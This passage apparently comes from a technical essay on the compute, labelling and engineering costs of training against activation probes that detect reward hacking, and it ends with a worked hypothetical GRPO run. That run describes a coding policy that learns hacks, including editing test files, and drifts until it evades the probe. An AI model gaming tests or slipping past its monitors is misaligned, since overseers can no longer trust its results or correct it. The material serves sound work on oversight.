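A probe needs little extra compute if it reads activations the model has already computed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with virtually no additional computation. That work, from Anthropic, concerns attempts to bypass a deployed model's safeguards. In reinforcement learning, the extra compute goes into obtaining the activations, which raised the total for a run from 12 GPU-hours to 17.5 in the December 2025 benchmark on LeetCode problems. Many training systems already run the policy over finished rollouts to compute log-probabilities, and a probe could read the policy's activations during that pass.

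A frozen copy always needs its own forward pass. In Parekh and Goyal's measurements on an A100 GPU, scoring one programming rollout took about 319 milliseconds, compared with about 533 milliseconds for the policy's forward and backward pass. Scoring therefore adds about 60% to the update stage. Its share of the whole run is smaller, because neither figure includes generating the rollout, which is often the slowest stage. The copy needs no gradients or optimiser state, but the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model still take up about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

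Fitting the probe took about 2 GPU-hours per domain, while the eight training runs took about 480 GPU-hours on faster H100 GPUs, or 60 each on average. Ten refits at 2 GPU-hours each would add a third to the GPU-hours of an average run.

Refitting a probe that reads the policy uses most of its compute on re-encoding the labelled data with the current model. The harmfulness runs in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* had 50 steps and 1,500 labelled completions. If every refit re-encoded the full set, a run needed 75,000 forward passes for refitting, while the model wrote only 800 completions of its own. That fits the described method, which refits the probe on the original labelled pairs using the current model's activations, but an implementation could save time by re-encoding only part of the set. A forward pass is also much faster than writing a completion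 of the same length, because the model processes all the tokens at once. Fitting the linear probe took 2,000 small optimisation steps after each update, which is little compute compared with re-encoding.

This ratio of almost 94 passes per completion is high because each step used only 16 prompts. The LeetCode benchmark generated 256 rollouts per step for 200 steps. Re-encoding 1,500 texts at every step of such a run would take 300,000 passes, or about six per rollout. Re-encoding them every 20 steps would take 15,000, or about 0.3 per rollout, so compute is unlikely to rule out periodic refits in larger runs.

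### Labels and engineering time

Labels can cost far more than compute if people have to supply them. If a reviewer needs five minutes to decide whether a program contains a hack, 200 labels take about 17 hours, and the 10,000 labels needed to notice a fall in recall from 90% to 80% take more than 800 hours. Automatic labels require compute instead of reviewers' time. Parekh and Goyal's method prompts the model for an answer of up to 64 tokens after every reasoning step, so a rollout with 30 steps needs 30 extra answers.

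A refit may not need many positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, fitted probes for spam and dishonesty with very few. With one to ten positives, adding many negatives worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Having a language model write variations of the real positives helped about as much as doubling the number of real positives, but too many variations made the probe worse. Larger models needed fewer positives. With these methods, fitting a probe for a newly discovered hack takes fewer real positives, but testing it takes as many as before.

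People who work on these systems disagree about the engineering effort. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda argues that adding internals to the training systems of leading AI companies would be a "massive pain". When a commenter objected that a probe score could simply be added to the reward, he agreed that this case was easier but found both ways of doing it unattractive. The company could run the probe while the model generates text, which means changing the sampling software, or run the model again afterwards, which adds significant overhead. He considers regular refits worse because they add an unusual operation to an expensive and delicate process.

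Another commenter estimated that the changes would take "at most a few days" and carry little risk, since a probe uses little memory and compute, and did not think regular refitting was much harder. A commenter also pointed out that a reward model with a linear output layer is much like a probe on the final layer, and that companies have long used such reward models.

Nobody in the exchange offers measurements, and the two sides may be estimating the work for different jobs. A few days is plausible for writing code that reads activations and fits a linear classifier. A dependable refitting system also needs a supply of labels, checks on each new probe, version records and a way to return to the previous probe. Huang and colleagues show that refitting in the background can work, but they used a tiny probe, automatic labels and a single simulated task.

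### A worked run

Suppose a developer uses GRPO and LoRA to train a coding policy for 400 steps of 256 rollouts each. A probe on the policy's activations detects reward hacking, and a penalty based on its score is subtracted from the reward. At the start of training, the probe has an AUROC of 0.99, 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on a fixed set of 500 hacks and 500 honest programs. The developer can pay for 1,000 new labels, which take about 83 hours of review.

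Every 20 steps, the current policy re-encodes the fixed set, and the starting model processes one batch of 256 new rollouts. This adds about 25,000 forward passes over the run, or one for every four rollouts. If each pass takes 60% as long as a policy update on one rollout, as Parekh and Goyal measured, the checks add about 15% to the time taken by the update stage.

At step 100, the flag rate has fallen sharply. On the same new rollouts, the policy's scores average one standard deviation below the starting model's. The fixed set still gives an AUROC of 0.99, but at the old threshold recall is 61% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. Because the probe still ranks rollouts well, the developer only resets the threshold, using labels on 200 random new rollouts, 190 of which are honest. For a 2% false-positive rate, Huang and colleagues' rule places the threshold at the third-highest honest score.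 The probe now catches nine of the ten hacks in the sample. Ten hacks are too few to confirm 90% recall, but the result gives no reason to do more.

At step 160, AUROC on the fixed set has dropped to 0.93. The developer fits a new probe on 700 of the re-encoded texts and tests it on the other 300, where it reaches 0.98. The old weights no longer match the policy's activations, but the existing labels are enough to fit new ones. The refit needs no further forward passes because the check has already produced the activations. The developer re-encodes the 190 honest rollouts from step 100 to set the new threshold.

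At step 220, the probe's results on the fixed set look good, but the reward is rising while the pass rate on hidden tests falls. The developer labels another 200 random rollouts and finds 12 hacks, of which the probe caught four. The interval for recall is 14% to 61%, so even this small sample is enough to rule out 90% recall. All eight missed hacks edit the test file, which no program in the fixed set does, so re-encoding that set again would not help.

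The developer uses a text search to find recent rollouts that touch the test file, labels 300 of them, and finds 120 hacks. A new probe fitted on 80 of these hacks and the old examples catches 35 of the other 40, with an interval of 74% to 95%, and still detects the older hacks. The new probe replaces the old one at the next policy update, after both have scored one batch. The developer saves the policy before the switch and has 300 labels left.

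At step 300, hidden-test results fall again. A third audit of 200 rollouts finds 40 hacks of several new kinds, and the probe catches only eight. A new probe trained with some of these hacks reaches an AUROC of 0.65 on the rest. The developer can label only 100 more rollouts, which would yield about 20 more hacks. Even if another refitted probe caught 18 of them, its true recall could be from 70% to 97%, and the policy has already found new hacks twice. The developer stops the run, returns to the checkpoint from step 100, where the probe still caught most hacks, and closes the loopholes in the tests before training again.
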